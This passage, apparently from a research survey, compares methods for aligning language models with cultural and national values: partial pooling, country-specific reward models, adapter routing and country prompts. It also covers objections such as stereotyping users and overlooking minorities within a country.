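| B | 25 | 80 | 0.50 | 65 | 10, 10, 7.1 |
| C | 4 | 100 | 0.14 | 57 | 25, 10, 9.3 |

Country B benefits most from combining its own result with the shared average. The two are equally unreliable, and using both cuts the typical error by almost a third.

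The right amount of pooling depends on the question. With 25 raters, the differences among the twelve Asian places discussed earlier would raise the weight on a country's own result to 0.92 for the importance of religion and 0.78 for same-sex marriage. An Asian average would then have little influence on the estimate for religion.

The method misrepresents small groups with unusual views. If 80 percent of people in Country B prefer tact, estimates from samples of 25 will average only 65 percent. More raters would fix this, and so might a closer reference group, such as neighbouring countries that have given similar answers on related questions.

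A developer can apply the same idea to a model by giving each group k its own adjustment δₖ to the shared parameters θ and minimising

Σ [Lₖ(θ + δₖ) + λ‖δₖ‖²],

where Lₖ is the total loss on the group's examples and λ sets the penalty for departing from the shared model. With few examples the penalty keeps δₖ small, and with many the data outweigh it.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method. Each country's reward model starts from a shared one, and a choice gets less weight in training if the shared model scores the rejected answer well above the chosen one. If the gap is two points, the choice can count for as little as 14 percent of its normal weight. This happens however many people in the country made the same choice, whereas in partial pooling enough data can outweigh the shared average.

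The seven countries studied include Israel but none in East, South or Southeast Asia. The best version predicted 63.4 percent of people's choices, compared with 62.1 percent for ordinary training on each country's data. But on choices that contradicted the shared model, down-weighting alone cut accuracy from 27 to 18 percent. The researchers want to limit harmful or mistaken preferences. Some of the choices that were no longer predicted correctly may have been both, but others may have reflected real differences between countries.

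### Separate adapters and routing

Separate adapters need a router to choose among them. The router that Zhang and colleagues designed can also output "Others", which switches off every adapter. They did not test tasks that involve several cultures at once, such as advice about a wedding between a Tamil family and a Chinese family in Singapore.

*CuMA* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects adapters based on the person as well as the text. The system converts a profile, such as that of a 55-year-old Buddhist in Thailand, into a list of numbers, which the router uses to combine two of eight adapters. With Qwen3 8B, this predicted 50.6 percent of World Values Survey answers correctly, compared with 45.5 percent for training all of the model's parameters on the pooled data and 34.9 percent for describing the person in a prompt without any training. When the researchers hid the profile from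 the router, accuracy fell to 47.1 percent, so using the profile for routing accounts for only part of the improvement.

Sun and colleagues also report an average Wasserstein distance of 0.188 between the model's answers and people's. This cannot be the average of the distances for their nine cultural clusters, which are all at least 0.197, including 0.239 for the Confucian cluster and 0.232 for South and Southeast Asia. The overall figure may come from pooled answer distributions, in which errors for different clusters cancel out. The paper does not break the clusters down by country.

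One argument for routing is that a model without it must settle on a "diluted middle". The proof assumes that differences between groups are much larger than those within them, and that the model can express only one central answer. Surveys contradict the first assumption for most values, and a language model can spread its probability over several answers. Routing may still be worthwhile, but it requires a profile that users may not want to give, and it makes the model somewhat slower.

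### Naming the country in a prompt

Prompting requires the fewest resources. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of asking 101 World Values Survey questions in 13 combinations of language and country. One gave only the question in the local language. Another added "I am from" the country, a third told the model to answer as if it were from there, and the fourth asked how someone from there would answer.

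The table shows how many points closer to public opinion each prompt brought the model, on a 100-point scale, compared with its default answer in English. Negative figures mean the model moved further away.

| Model | Local language only | User's country | Role-play | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.5 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.2 | 3.8 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
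| Qwen3 235B | −3.4 | −0.7 | 2.0 | 3.4 |

Asking for a forecast worked best for every model except Claude, which did about equally well with all three country prompts. Stating the user's country moved GPT-5.4's answers by 17 points on average but brought them less than one point closer to the public's, so a visible change in an answer is poor evidence that the model has adapted well. Gemini's results leave out many questions because it gave a usable answer to only 79 percent of the forecasting prompts.

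India and China were among the countries with the largest gains. With Hindi prompts, forecasting brought Gemini 10.8 points closer to Indian opinion, GPT-5.4 9.3, Qwen 4.2 and Claude 3.2. Airavata, one of the Indic models discussed earlier, gained 3.1. These gains partly reflect how far the default answers were from Indian and Chinese opinion. Britain, Canada and the United States gained little, probably because the default answers were already closer to opinion there.

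The improvements were largest on religion and much smaller on institutions and democracy. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated Indians' trust in institutions and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported.

After forecasting, GPT-5.4 was still 27 points from the public on average. No model could have reduced this gap to zero, because each gave one answer per question and the researchers compared it with the distribution of public answers. In the earlier four-option example, even the best single answer is 27 points away.

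Abels and colleagues found that country prompts also produce too little variety. They did better with descriptions of real respondents' values, based on the questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. The model answered once for each description, and the researchers averaged the results. This reduced errors for most combinations of model and country. They then restored more of the spread with

qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) exp(βrₖ),

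where pₖ is the model's probability for option k and rₖ is the option's position on the scale. A T above 1 flattens the distribution, and β keeps the average answer unchanged. The technique is useful for estimating opinion in Japan, but it does not tell an assistant what one Japanese user wants.

### Objections to cultural tailoring

Inferring a person's values from their country can easily stereotype them. Indians are almost evenly divided on same-sex marriage, so a model that assumed every Indian user favoured it would be wrong almost half the time. The Singapore fine-tuning experiments showed that more detailed labels help only on questions where the labels predict opinion. Knowing a user's country is more useful for factual questions whose answers depend on it, such as the legal driving age.

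Protecting each country's preferences can still leave minorities within that country unprotected. In Ali and colleagues' study, agreement about toxicity within each gender, political or racial group was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A majority vote within any of these groups would have discarded many dissenting ratings. Grouping raters by their choices, as Chakraborty and colleagues do, may reveal such minorities, and users can also state their own preferences. Neither method helps people who never gave feedback or do not know they can ask for something different.

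Some norms should not vary between groups, such as the rule against wife-beating discussed earlier. Max-min training treats these norms like matters of legitimate disagreement, so it would try to satisfy even a group that was unhappy only because the model refused to screen out job applicants by caste. Developers have to decide which preferences count before they optimise for them, and people in the affected countries, including those the norms are meant to protect, should have a say.

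Users may also want a model to be neutral between cultures. In *CoCoA*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to favour a local name only when the context calls for one. For example, a model should prefer *sikhye*, a sweet rice drink, to espresso in a sentence about a Korean dessert drink, but favour neither in a sentence about drinking alone at home. Across nine Asian languages and Arabic, the share of pairs in which the models preferred the wrong culture's name fell from 43 to 24 percent when the context gave a cue. Without a cue, they chose the non-local name 50.2 percent of the time, close to the target of 50. Like *Camellia*, which supplied the data for the Asian languages, the test does not compare Asian cultures with one another.

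Developers also call for restraint in their published policies. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to act, where feasible, in ways that people with very different values could reasonably accept, and to avoid reducing the world's diversity. On contested political questions, they should normally give balanced information without volunteering an opinion, but not invent balance where the evidence is clear. In the versions of its Model Spec published in 2025, OpenAI similarly tells models to be objective by default, to describe significant perspectives fairly and not to change a position just to agree with the user.

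These policies set a different goal from matching a survey. A model that gave everyone the same balanced account of same-sex marriage would match Indonesian opinion poorly, but a user in Jakarta might want that account. If the same user asked what Indonesians think of same-sex marriage, the model should report that very few favour legalising it.
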